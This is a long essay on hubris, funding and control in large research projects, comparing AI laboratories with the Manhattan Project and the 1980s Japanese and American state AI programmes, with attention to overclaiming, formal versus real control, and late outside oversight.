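# Hubris and control in large AI projects: how they start, who pays for them and who decides their course

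## How large research projects start, and what it means to control one

A large research project is an attempt to discover or build something new that costs more than any university department or ordinary company can pay alone. The best-known example is the atomic bomb programme of the Second World War. Recent examples include the efforts to train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems at companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and the Chinese firm DeepSeek. Their stated goal is often artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, although each company defines it somewhat differently.

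Critics often accuse the founders of large research projects of hubris, a Greek word for the pride that comes before ruin. They may mean that the founders promised results they did not know they could deliver, or that they made a decision they had no right to make. The charge also raises the question of who controls a project, because the people who start one often do not direct it ten years later.

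### From a conviction to a large budget

Many large projects grow in a similar way. A few people become convinced that something is possible, usually before most of their colleagues agree. They look for a patron to supply the money, machines or legal authority the project needs. The patron may be an army, a ministry, a rich individual, or a company with spare compute (the hardware and running time that AI models need). The founders choose a legal form, such as a government laboratory, a company or a charity, which determines who can appoint and dismiss whom. Then the cost jumps, often because early results suggest that a much bigger version would work. If the first patron cannot pay the new bill, the founders go to another, who sets new terms, such as a board seat, an exclusive licence or a share of the profits. By then the founders have staff to pay and find it hard to refuse.

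The Sydney Opera House, though not a research project, shows how early commitments bind a funder and how a funder can end a dispute by withholding money. Peter and Flyvbjerg recount in *Megaprojects and getting big things done with Bent Flyvbjerg* that after the Danish architect Jørn Utzon won the design competition, the government wanted construction to start before the final drawings existed, because it feared that a new government would cancel the project. The builders had to dynamite parts of their own work, and the cost overran by 1,400%. When relations broke down, the New South Wales government stopped paying Utzon, who went home to Denmark and left the interior to another architect. Starting early to make a project expensive to cancel is a familiar tactic. *Why do large projects go over budget?*, from strategy+business, quotes Willie Brown, a former mayor of San Francisco, who recommended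 digging a hole so big that the city would have to find the money to fill it.

### Overclaiming and overreach

Overclaiming means promising results that the project's own evidence does not support. Overreach means that a small group makes a decision that binds people who had no say in it. Either can occur without the other. A team that exaggerates the prospects of a harmless translation program overclaims, but only its investors suffer. A team that describes its prospects accurately still overreaches if an accident in its laboratory could endanger a city whose residents nobody consulted. Every new technology affects strangers to some degree, so the charge of overreach is only meaningful when the effect is serious and hard to undo. The danger grows when several groups could each act alone, because the most optimistic of them then decides for everyone, which philosophers call the unilateralist's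 curse.

Overclaiming may be honest or dishonest. Bent Flyvbjerg, an Oxford scholar of project management, spent years arguing with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman about which is more common. Kahneman attributed cost overruns to optimism bias, an unconscious tendency to expect things to go well, while Flyvbjerg attributed them to strategic misrepresentation, in which planners knowingly understate costs to win approval. In *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2021), Flyvbjerg reports that the two came to agree that both causes operate, and that deliberate distortion plays a larger part as the stakes and the political pressure rise. One consultant told him that an engineer, when asked why cost estimates always came out too low, answered that with true figures "nothing would be built".

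Whether founders lied or were merely hopeful matters for blame, but either way, a patron who picks the proposal with the most optimistic figures will tend to fund the plans with the largest errors. Flyvbjerg calls this the survival of the unfittest. A historian can look for overclaiming without knowing whether the founders believed their promises, by comparing those promises with what the founders' own tests and calculations supported at the time.

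### Why hubris is hard to establish

Most people judge a project by how it ended. Suppose ten teams each say they are 90% sure of success, but each has only one chance in ten. On average, nine will fail and look foolish and one will succeed and look visionary, although all ten were equally overconfident. Hindsight bias, the tendency to see past events as having been predictable, makes this mistake even harder to notice. Flyvbjerg describes how Geoffrey Faber staked his own money, his mother's and that of a few friends on a new publishing house in the 1920s. A year later it was close to bankruptcy, and Faber wrote in his diary that he found his earlier confidence hard to justify. Because the firm survived, as Faber & Faber, that confidence can now look like foresight.

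One way to detect overconfidence is to collect many forecasts and check whether more of them are wrong than the forecasters expected, since a single wrong forecast doesn't show it. In an experiment that Flyvbjerg takes from Kahneman, finance chiefs of large American companies predicted the next year's stock market return and gave a range that they expected to contain the true figure 80% of the time. The true figure fell outside the range in 67% of cases, compared with the 20% they had allowed for.

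*The Hubris Hypothesis of Corporate Takeovers* (Roll, 1986) proposes that managers who buy other companies often overpay because they trust their own valuation above the market's. The bidder with the most inflated estimate tends to win, so takeovers can go ahead even when the merger creates no gain.

*Who Makes Acquisitions?* (Malmendier and Tate, 2004) tests the idea using what chief executives did with their own money, rather than judging them by their results. An executive whose pay and career already depend on one company should normally cash in stock options well before they expire. Malmendier and Tate classed executives as overconfident if they held their options until the final year. Among large American companies between 1980 and 1994, these executives made more acquisitions than others, and investors reacted worse to their bids. Inside knowledge does not seem to explain why they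 held on, since on average they would have gained by cashing in earlier.

In the study's model, *e* is the real gain from a merger and *ê* is the extra gain that an overconfident executive imagines. A rational executive goes ahead when *e* > 0. An overconfident one with enough cash goes ahead when *e* + *ê* > 0, which includes some mergers that destroy value. An overconfident executive who has to pay in new shares thinks those shares are undervalued, and may even turn down a good deal. As the model predicts, the effect of overconfidence was strongest in companies with plenty of cash or room to borrow. Takeovers are very different from research, but the result suggests looking closely at projects whose founders never had to convince a sceptical outsider of what their plans were worth.

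### How often large projects keep their promises

Flyvbjerg has also assembled a database of finished projects, which by 2023 held more than 16,000, from dams and railways to IT systems. According to strategy+business, 91.5% of them went over budget, over schedule or both, and the average cost overrun was 62%. A minority of projects did far worse than that average. About 18% of IT projects ran more than 50% over budget, and the average overrun among those was 447%.

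Newer figures come from Alexander Budzier, an Oxford colleague who has written with Flyvbjerg. His dataset covers more than 22,000 projects in 126 countries, and the Project Management Institute's *What 22,000 Projects Reveal About Success and Failure* (2026) gives the shares that succeeded:

| Standard | Share of projects |
|---|---|
| On budget or better | 50% |
| On budget and on time | 8% |
| On budget, on time and with the promised benefits | 0.5% |

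The database behind these figures includes projects of all sizes, as Peter and Flyvbjerg make clear, though journalists often describe it as a record of megaprojects. Budzier also runs a firm that sells advice on managing projects, which gives him an interest in the message. And the figures measure whether projects delivered what was promised, not whether they were worth doing. The Opera House went over budget and finished late, but it became one of the most famous buildings in the world. Budzier's opposite example is a German supermarket chain that spent half a billion euros on an accounting system. The system went live on time and won awards, but fifteen months later a new chief executive scrapped it because it did not suit the business.

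A missed promise also does not show which fault caused it. *Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late?* (2018) observes that Flyvbjerg explains overruns by the attitudes of the people involved and gives little weight to a project's particular features. That explanation is easier to accept for a motorway than for research, where a team may be late because nobody could have known how an experiment would turn out.

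A very ambitious project can also be proposed without overclaiming. When NASA's engineers estimated the cost of the Apollo moon programme at $10 billion, the agency's leaders told them they had assumed everything would work. The engineers raised the figure to $13 billion. The leaders then asked Congress for $20 billion and got it. According to Flyvbjerg, they delivered the programme on budget.

### Formal and real control

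Formal control is the legal right to decide, through board seats, votes or statutory powers. Real control is the ability to get one's way in practice, through money, staff, compute or information. The distinction comes from economics. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models a superior who has the right to overrule a subordinate but often knows less.

In their model, the superior has a chance *E* of learning which projects are worth doing, and the subordinate has a chance *e*. An informed superior picks the project she prefers. An uninformed superior does best to approve an informed subordinate's suggestion, as long as their interests overlap enough, because choosing blindly could be worse. The subordinate therefore gets his way with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*. If a board learns enough to judge one proposal in ten and management understands nine in ten,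 management decides 81% of the time and the board 10%, even though the board keeps all its legal rights. In the remaining 9%, neither knows enough and nothing goes ahead.

Aghion and Tirole found that subordinates gain real control when their superiors are overloaded, when decisions are urgent and when several superiors share oversight. Closer supervision also makes staff put less effort into finding good projects, because they expect to be overruled.

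Information is only one source of real control. If a laboratory's board may dismiss its director at any time, but all the employees would follow the director to a rival, the board can't use that right without destroying the laboratory. OpenAI's board faced a threat of this kind in November 2023. A patron who can cut off funding or compute has similar power, even without a vote.

AI companies have used several legal devices to settle in advance who has formal control. One is the public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside the interests of shareholders. This duty protects directors who turn down profit for that purpose. It does much less to make them do so, because shareholders still elect the board and, in Delaware, where many American companies register, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over neglect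 of the purpose.

A nonprofit parent is a charity or similar body that controls a company, usually through the right to appoint the company's directors. The nonprofit has no shareholders and its board must serve its stated mission, while the company can take money from investors. The arrangement is harder to sustain when the company holds nearly all the staff, cash and compute and the parent has little besides its votes.

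Supervoting shares favour founders by giving them far more votes than their economic stake would. Suppose a founder owns 20 of a company's 100 shares, and each of those 20 carries ten votes while the other 80 carry one each. The founder then has 200 of the 280 votes, or 71%, with a fifth of the economic stake, and the other owners cannot outvote the founder on anything that a simple majority decides.

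### Why outsiders arrive late

A check is any person or body, inside or outside a project, with the right to stop or change it. The British scholar David Collingridge explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) why outside checks tend to come at the wrong time. While a technology is new, a government could easily change its course but does not know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, companies, workers and customers depend on the technology, and "change has become expensive, difficult and time consuming" (Collingridge, quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?*, 2012). *Social Control of Technological Risks* attributes this later difficulty to the groups that form around a technology and have an interest in keeping it going.

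The tendency Collingridge described is stronger in some cases than in others. People can foresee some dangers before a technology is built, and some technologies stay easy to withdraw. One rough way to compare cases is by their governance lag, the time from when a project can first seriously affect outsiders to when someone outside it can stop it. Ignorance of the effects can lengthen the lag, and so can secrecy, since nobody can regulate a project they have not heard of.

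### Promises about AGI

Founders need to describe the future, and some critics hold that these descriptions have become a means of control. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) uses "deep hype" to mean promises of a transformed civilisation that are so distant and vague that almost nobody can check them. Ordinary hype about a product fades when customers try the product, but AGI has no agreed definition or arrival date. In 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave it an even chance of arriving by 2028. In 2024 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that it could come as early as 2026 but could also take much longer.

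On this account the promise attracts money because investors fear missing out on something enormous. In April 2025 OpenAI raised up to $40 billion, then the largest private funding round by a technology company, while researchers still disagreed about whether existing methods could produce AGI. Belsunces Gonçalves argues that the promise also shapes policy. Regulation looks futile or dangerous to people who believe that AGI is inevitable and that a rival country may build it first. Warnings of catastrophe can have the same effect as promises of abundance, since they make the companies' leaders look like the natural guardians of the technology.

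Belsunces Gonçalves describes the incentives well but gives little evidence of their effects. He interprets a selection of public statements and does not measure whether they changed any investor's or legislator's mind. He also describes AGI as technically infeasible, although he reports that this is disputed. Some promises also come true. In 2020 OpenAI researchers published evidence that language models improve as they grow larger, and Belsunces Gonçalves concedes that the later success of ChatGPT strengthened their case. An investor who had dismissed the claim as hype would have been wrong. A vague promise with a distant date deserves suspicion, but whether it was overclaiming depends on the evidence that supported it when the founders made it.

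### Four questions for eight cases

The cases are the atomic bomb, the first state AI programmes in Japan and the United States, recombinant DNA (the joining of genes from different organisms), DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, the founder-controlled laboratories xAI and DeepSeek, and the pauses in AI training of 2026. The same four questions apply to each:

1. Who started it, and why?
2. Who paid, and what did they get in return?
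3. What check did the founders or their patrons build in?
4. What happened when someone used that check?

Founders often claim that their project is unlike anything before it, a belief Flyvbjerg calls uniqueness bias. He cites research on IT projects in which managers who saw their projects as unique performed significantly worse than others. NASA's leaders resisted calling even the first moon landing unique. Older projects show how patrons, boards and staff behaved when large sums and serious risks were at stake, though nobody can predict from them what an AI laboratory will do.

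Eight cases cannot establish causes. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) used a similar method, applying six fixed questions to six ways of governing AI and requiring good documentation for each. It warned that such a sample can reveal patterns without explaining them. The eight projects here were also chosen because they are well documented, so they are far from a random sample. Projects leave good records when they succeed, end in court or frighten the public. Many others ran out of money before anyone wrote about them, so these cases provide little evidence of how often a small group with a strong conviction gets far enough to need a check.

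## The Manhattan Project, 1939–1946

The Manhattan Project was the American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. It began with a few physicists, most of them refugees from Europe, who feared that Germany would build one first. Germany had surrendered by the time the bombs were ready, and the United States dropped two on Japan against the advice of some of the scientists who had pressed for the work. People still invoke the project when they want to attempt something enormous quickly, as Sam Altman of OpenAI did in 2015 when he used the phrase "Manhattan Project for AI".

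### Szilard, Einstein and the first $6,000

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had left Germany when the Nazis took power, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in London in 1933. He imagined an atom that would split when struck by a neutron and release two more neutrons, which would split two more atoms, then four. Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, had just dismissed the idea of power from atoms as "moonshine". Szilard did not know which element would do this until December 1938, when the German chemist Otto Hahn discovered fission, the splitting of uranium atoms. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord recounts in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022) that three other physicists then saw the possibility of a chain reaction within about a week of one another. By the end of April 1939, the German war office had a secret nuclear project.

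Scientists were the first to impose secrecy on this research. In March 1939 Szilard and another Hungarian, Edward Teller, argued against publishing results on the chain reaction. The Italian physicist Enrico Fermi wanted to publish but accepted that he was outvoted. A French team under Frédéric Joliot-Curie published anyway, so the New York group's vote made little difference. This was an example of the unilateralist's curse, since one willing team was enough to release the information.

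Szilard also wanted government money. He, Teller and Eugene Wigner approached Albert Einstein, whose name a president would recognise, and Einstein signed a letter to Franklin Roosevelt dated 2 August 1939. The letter warned that uranium might be used to make extremely powerful bombs and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. Roosevelt received the letter in October and set up a Uranium Committee under Lyman Briggs, a government physicist. The army and navy provided about $6,000 for graphite and other materials. In Ord's judgement, the committee was badly run and short of resources, and held the American work back for years.

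### The MAUD report

The push for a much larger programme came from Britain. In February 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two exiles working there, estimated that a bomb would need only a pound or two of uranium-235, the form that makes up 0.7% of natural uranium. A French physicist had published an estimate of 44 tons the year before. The British government set up a committee, code-named MAUD, which reported in July 1941 that a bomb was feasible.

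Briggs filed his copy away without showing it to the American scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian in the British programme, flew to the United States to ask why nobody had replied, and found out what Briggs had done. He told the physicist Ernest Lawrence about the British results, and the two men argued in Washington for a bigger effort. In October 1941 Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research office, took the findings to Roosevelt, who approved an expanded programme.

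The British committee had the physics roughly right and the costs badly wrong, as Ord's comparison of its estimates with the American results shows:

| | MAUD report, 1941 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium in one bomb | 10 kg of uranium-235 | 64 kg, of which 80% was uranium-235 |
| Force of the explosion | 3,600 tons of TNT | about 13,000 tons of TNT |
| Cost of the uranium plant | $20 million | at least $870 million |
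| Running cost per bomb | $1.4 million | about $97 million |

The plant cost more than forty times the estimate, partly because the Americans used far more uranium in each bomb than the British had assumed and built several kinds of separation plant at once in case one failed. The rest of the gap came from a serious mistake, but it is hard to call it overclaiming, because nobody had ever separated uranium on an industrial scale and the committee had no tests of its own to contradict its figures. Some experts overestimated the effort instead. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr said in 1939 that a bomb would require turning the whole United States into a factory, but the programme employed only about 0.2% of the country's workforce at its peak.

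### The army takes over

Roosevelt brought in the army in June 1942, because the programme now needed factories more than laboratories. In September the army gave command to Leslie Groves, an engineer who had overseen the construction of the Pentagon. Groves obtained the highest wartime priority for supplies and chose Robert Oppenheimer to direct the laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, where scientists would design the weapon. According to Ord, the government had spent $15 million on the bomb in the previous three years, and it spent more than a hundred times as much in the next three.

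The usual figures for the project's cost and workforce, $2 billion and 130,000 people, are slightly rounded up. Ord puts spending to the end of August 1945 at $1.83 billion, including $76 million for refitting bombers and training their crews. Employment peaked in June 1944 at a little over 125,000, not counting several thousand soldiers. Many workers soon quit, so around 500,000 people worked on the project at some point. The total cost equalled about nine days of American war spending.

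Most of the money went on construction. The uranium plants and other works at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, took 60% of the budget, and the plutonium works at Hanford, in Washington State, took another 20%. Los Alamos and all other research together took 8%. The scientists remained very hard to replace, since no country could train more first-rate physicists in the middle of a war. But the bomb also depended on the plants, which Groves and the industrial contractors ran.

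### How control moved

The scientists lost their say over policy before the army joined the project. When Bush told Roosevelt about the MAUD report in October 1941, he mentioned that British scientists also advised on how to use the weapon. Roosevelt decided that American scientists would not, and reserved policy for a small group that included the vice president, the secretary of war, the army's chief of staff, Bush and the chemist James Conant. Bush then told the scientists not to discuss or suggest policy. Ord considers excluding them a large mistake, because they were doing much of the best thinking about the weapon's consequences while the politicians spent very little time on it.

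Groves next limited people at each site to learning only what their own jobs required, so a chemist at Oak Ridge might not know what the product was for. The rule slowed leaks, but it could be dangerous. Richard Feynman, then a young physicist at Los Alamos, later described visiting Oak Ridge, where staff were storing uranium without knowing that too much of it in one place could start a chain reaction. The army had to let him explain the physics before the staff could make the plant safe. Oppenheimer won an exception for Los Alamos, where scientists discussed one another's work at a weekly meeting. Across the project, though, people with doubts had few others to share them with.

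Congress also knew little about the project. The War Department hid the costs inside general budget lines for army engineering and war production, and waited until 1944 to brief a few congressional leaders. Harry Truman, then a senator, led an inquiry into waste in war spending and asked about the enormous plant at Hanford. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, asked him to drop the matter, and he did. Truman received his first full briefing on 25 April 1945, nearly two weeks after he became president.

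Secrecy worked far less well against the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed Moscow detailed information about the plutonium bomb, and other spies sent material from elsewhere in the project. In 1944 the head of the Soviet programme knew much more about the American bomb than almost anyone in Congress, which was funding it. He reported that year that his latest batch of documents ran to about 3,000 pages.

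### A purpose that outlived its reason

Many of the scientists had joined to deter Hitler. They reasoned that if Germany might build a bomb, the only protection was to have one too and threaten to retaliate. Rotblat (2001), in *The Early Days of Pugwash*, writes that Germany had practically abandoned its bomb project as early as 1942, the year the American project began to grow rapidly.

The Allies did not know this. Ord finds it puzzling that they spied so little on the German programme, given that they repeatedly sabotaged the Norwegian plant supplying it with heavy water, which German scientists needed for a reactor. The Americans looked for information in Italy during the invasion, but made their greatest effort after the Normandy landings, when they sent agents ahead of the advancing troops to find out how far the Germans had got. In November 1944 one American team found documents in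 Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come to Los Alamos with the British team, then asked to leave. He described his decision in *Leaving the bomb project* (1985), part of which the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History reprints as *Rotblat Account*. His doubts had begun in March 1944, when Groves remarked over dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, who were then allies. Rotblat admits he could not recall Groves's exact words, but Groves testified in 1954 that he had regarded Russia as the enemy from about two weeks after he took charge, which makes the story easier to believe.

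When Rotblat said he wanted to leave, the head of security at Los Alamos produced a thick file of allegations that he was a Soviet spy. Rotblat showed that the details were false, and the security chief conceded that the file was worthless. He still forbade Rotblat to tell colleagues why he was leaving. Rotblat was to say instead that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944.

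Rotblat later asked himself why others with the same motive had stayed. The most common reason he heard was curiosity. They wanted to see whether the bomb would work and would argue about its use after the test. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly. Others agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. In his view, most of the scientists had no moral qualms and were content to let others decide. This is one man's impression, and he was not allowed to discuss the question with colleagues once he had decided to leave. But it would explain why the others did not resign, even if none of them had changed their mind about Germany.

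The political leaders had never seen Germany as the only possible target. In September 1944, two months before the Strasbourg discovery, Roosevelt and the British prime minister, Winston Churchill, agreed privately that they might use the bomb against Japan. The project continued after its original purpose had vanished because its leaders had another, which many of the people building the bomb had not agreed to when they joined.

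### Objections in 1945

In May 1945 Stimson formed the Interim Committee, a group of mostly civilian officials and advisers, to recommend how to use the bomb and how to govern atomic energy after the war. The scientists on its advisory panel were Oppenheimer, Fermi, Lawrence and Arthur Compton, who directed the project's research in Chicago. On 1 June the committee concluded that the United States should use the bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017).

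The main opposition came from Compton's own Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, which had finished most of its work on reactors and had more time to think about what came next. James Franck, a German Nobel laureate, chaired a committee of seven that included Szilard. Their *Report of the Committee on Political and Social Problems* (1945), usually called the Franck Report, argued that the United States could not keep the bomb to itself for more than a few years and that, without international control, an arms race would follow as soon as the world learned the weapon existed. Wellerstein (2012) explains in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)* that the committee proposed demonstrating the bomb before using it on any inhabited city.

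Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June. The Interim Committee asked its scientific panel to look for a harmless demonstration that might persuade Japan to surrender, and the panel reluctantly concluded that none would work. The bomb might fail in front of Japanese observers, and even a success might not convince them. The committee kept to its recommendation. But the Chicago scientists were right about the arms race. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, four years after the report, while Groves had expected it to take as long as twenty.

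Szilard then tried to reach the president directly. His first draft, reproduced in *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*, asked Truman not to use atomic bombs at all in the current phase of the war, and 59 people in Chicago signed it. To gain wider support, he rewrote it to ask that Truman not use the bombs before publishing the surrender terms and giving Japan the chance to accept them. The final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), is dated 17 July, the day after the first test. Published counts of its signatures range from 68 to 71, and the best supported is 70, including Szilard's.

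Truman did not see the petition before the bombing of Hiroshima. Ord writes that it went through James Byrnes, who opposed it, whereas Mitchell (2025), in *On July 4, 1945*, blames Groves. Mitchell's account fits the dates better. Szilard gave the petition to Compton, who sent it on through the army, and Groves held it for about a week before passing it to Stimson's office on 1 August. By then Truman and Byrnes, who had become secretary of state, were in Germany for the Potsdam conference. Ord adds that Groves responded to the petition by acting against Szilard and dismissing many of the signatories.

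Szilard had met Byrnes that spring, and he recalled Byrnes telling him that Congress would want to know what it had got for its two billion dollars. If Byrnes did say this, he was treating money already spent as a reason to continue, which is the reasoning the mayor relied on when he recommended digging a hole too big to abandon. Nobody can establish how much the cost influenced the final decision to use the bomb. The main argument for using it was that an invasion of Japan might kill many more people than the bombings would.

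### Would the atmosphere burn?

While the project was still small, its scientists had to judge whether their work could kill everyone on Earth. In the summer of 1942 Oppenheimer gathered about eight physicists in Berkeley to discuss bomb designs. Teller asked whether the heat of an atomic explosion could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. The energy released might fuse more nuclei in the surrounding air, until the reaction had spread through the whole atmosphere. Oppenheimer was alarmed and took the question to Compton, his superior.

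Hans Bethe, who later headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos, did the calculations. He said in an interview published by Horgan in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* that he found the reaction incredibly unlikely and quickly convinced the others. Teller later gave the problem to Emil Konopinski, who worked through it in much more detail at Los Alamos.

Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in report LA-602, dated August 1946. It compares the rate at which fusing nitrogen releases energy in air at a given temperature with the rate at which the hot air loses energy as radiation. The reaction can spread only if it releases energy faster than the air loses it. In very hot air, nuclei pass energy to electrons, which give it off as radiation when they swerve past other nuclei. Because air is transparent to this radiation, most of it escapes and the hot region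 cools.

Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen fuses, so the three physicists chose assumptions that exaggerated the danger. For example, they supposed that two nitrogen nuclei reacted every time they touched. Even then, *L* stayed above *P* at every temperature. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes their conclusion that a self-spreading reaction was not "likely to be started", however hot the air became.

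They did find it disquieting that the ratio *L*/*P*, which they called the safety factor, fell to low single figures at around a hundred billion degrees. But a bomb would have to heat a ball of air more than fifty metres in radius to that temperature, and by their figures this would mean consuming about a thousand tonnes of nuclear explosive. The Hiroshima bomb contained 64 kilograms of uranium. They ended the report by admitting that a more complicated form of burning might be possible, and called for further work because their argument was complex and had little experimental support.

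Bethe (1946) gave the public a more reassuring account in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that March. He argued that a real bomb would heat the surrounding air to only about a million degrees, compared with some 20 million at the centre of the Sun, where nuclear reactions still take millions of years or more. The two accounts agree, but Bethe discussed only what an actual bomb would do, while LA-602 also covered temperatures that no existing bomb could produce.

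Both texts appeared after the first test, code-named Trinity, on 16 July 1945. Before the test, only project members checked the calculations, because secrecy ruled out outside review. Bethe said that even Compton, who had the authority to raise the alarm, never saw the figures. No known record shows that anyone put the question to Roosevelt or Truman. On the day of the test, Fermi jokingly offered bets on whether the atmosphere would catch fire.

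The best-known estimate of the danger is doubtful. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Compton about it. In Horgan's summary, Compton told her that he approved the test after calculating the odds of disaster at slightly less than one in three million. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* gives the more familiar version, in which Compton would go ahead only if the chance was below three in a million. The two numbers differ about ninefold, and the first is a calculated result while the second is a limit set in advance. Bethe said that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton and that there was no chance of disaster. The surviving calculation cannot settle the matter because it compares energy gained with energy lost and does not produce a probability.

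Ord worries that the physicists could have made a mistake. In 1954 Los Alamos scientists predicted that a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo would release the energy of 5 million tons of TNT. The explosion was three times as large because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute nothing. Ord argues that if experts could get that wrong with more time and knowledge, nobody should have been very sure of the wartime calculation. He suggests that the project could have asked a second team to work on the problem separately, or appointed people to make the best case against going ahead.

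The comparison is limited because the Castle Bravo team tried to predict the most likely result, whereas Konopinski and his colleagues deliberately assumed the worst. For a bomb of realistic size, their margin was so large that a threefold error would not have mattered. A second team would still have cost little compared with the $2 billion project, and it could have worked without breaking secrecy. The evidence indicates that the physicists were right about the air, so they did not overclaim. The decision was still overreach, because a few people in one country accepted a risk on behalf of everyone else, however small they believed it to be.

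### Did civilian control hold?

None of this proves that the government lost control of the bomb. Roosevelt, an elected president, approved the programme, gave it to the army and decided who would make policy. Stimson and the members of the Interim Committee were civilians. Truman had the right to refuse to use the bomb, and Szilard's petition acknowledged this by addressing him as commander-in-chief and asking him to decide differently. In a democracy, the people who invent a weapon have no special right to choose its targets, and it would have been more alarming if the project's physicists could have overruled the president.

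Real control is harder to judge. Truman inherited the bomb when it was nearly finished, and most of what he knew about it came from the people running the project. He was much like the superior in Aghion and Tirole's model who has the right to overrule a subordinate but too little information to do so. On 25 July 1945 the army ordered the air force to drop the first atomic bomb after about 3 August and further ones as soon as they were ready, so the bombing of Nagasaki needed no separate decision from the president. On 10 August, the day after that attack, Truman used the power he had held all along and ordered that no more atomic bombs be dropped without his express permission, and the army obeyed.

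The weak point was that no one outside this small circle both knew enough to object and was free to do so. Congress could have cut off the money, but few of its members knew what they were funding. The scientists knew but had orders to stay out of policy. People in other countries had no say, although the ignition question concerned them as much as it did Americans.

### The Atomic Energy Act and the Baruch Plan

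After the war the army backed a bill that would have left it with a large role in atomic energy. Scientists who had failed to influence the use of the bomb now lobbied openly against the bill, with more success. The Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946, gave the plants, laboratories and bombs to a commission of five civilians. It also created a joint committee of Congress to oversee the commission, so legislators finally had the right to intervene and some access to the facts. The commission took over on 1 January 1947.

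The length of the governance lag depends on when the danger to outsiders began. The Act was signed just over a year after the Trinity test, which spread radioactive fallout over New Mexico ranches whose owners had received no warning. The lag was three years and eight months if the danger began on 2 December 1942, when Fermi's team ran the first nuclear reactor under the stands of a football field in Chicago. Compton had allowed the experiment in the middle of a large city without asking the university's president. The Act came after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and it gave people outside the United States no check at all.

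The Baruch Plan was the American proposal for international control of atomic energy. The financier Bernard Baruch presented it to the United Nations in June 1946. An international authority would own or control all dangerous atomic activity and inspect every country. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working, and no state could use its veto to escape punishment for cheating. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first, refused to give up its veto and distrusted foreign inspectors. It was also well advanced on a bomb of its own, and the Americans tested two more of theirs in the Pacific during the negotiations. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe, whose summary appears in Marginal Revolution's *Lessons from the Baruch Plan for Nuclear Weapons* (2023), found that such radical schemes can attract broad support that is also "tenuous and cynical".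 They add that secrecy is likely to play an important part in such efforts and may do harm. Bohr had urged Roosevelt in 1944 to approach the Soviets before using the bomb, but Churchill had rejected the idea. By 1946 Stalin knew from his spies how much his allies had kept from him. He probably would not have accepted inspection on any terms, and the plan had failed by the end of the year.

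## The first state AI programmes: Fifth Generation and Strategic Computing, 1981–1993

In the early 1980s Japan and the United States each started a ten-year government programme to build computers that could reason, see and understand speech. Japan's was the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project, and the American one was the Strategic Computing Initiative. Both were public from the start, unlike the atomic bomb programme. Officials announced what the machines would be able to do, and often by when, because they had to persuade others to pay. Both programmes produced working parallel computers, which split a task among many processors, but neither came close to the machine intelligence its founders had described.

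### Japan's inference machines

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) announced its Fifth Generation project in October 1981, after three years of study. Engineers counted four generations of computers, from vacuum tubes to chips with a whole processor on them, and the ministry wanted to skip ahead to a fifth. People would talk to the new machines in ordinary language, and the machines would translate, interpret pictures and draw conclusions from stored knowledge.

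In April 1982 the ministry and the country's computer manufacturers set up the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) under Kazuhiro Fuchi, and the manufacturers lent it their staff. In *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, Ishikawa (1993) puts the investment at ¥54.15 billion, or $416.54 million, and the number of young engineers at around 100. The dollar figure implies a rate of 130 yen to the dollar. At the 1982 rate of about 250, the same yen sum would have been worth about $217 million, so comparisons with American spending depend heavily on which year's exchange rate is used.

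ICOT based all its work on logic programming, in which the programmer writes down facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them. For example, the facts might be that Anna is Ben's mother and Ben is Clara's father, and the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent. If someone asks for Clara's grandparents, the computer applies the rule to the facts and infers that Anna is one. A large collection of facts and rules allows many lines of reasoning, which separate processors can follow at the same time. The planners hoped for between 100 million and a billion inferences a second, when the machines of the day managed tens of thousands.

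The ministry kept a check on the work by dividing the project into three stages and planning each one in detail only at the end of the stage before, with a budget that depended on results. ICOT spent the first stage on single-processor machines, the second on the move to parallel ones, and the third on software and applications.

According to ICOT's *Overview of The Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project*, by 1992 the institute had built hardware with about 1,000 processors in total and written a parallel logic language called KL1, an operating system, a theorem prover, and demonstration programs for legal reasoning, genetic data and automatic programming. Parallel programs ran several dozen to several hundred times faster than on a single processor. Assessing its own work, ICOT concluded that the project had established the basic technology for large knowledge-processing systems.

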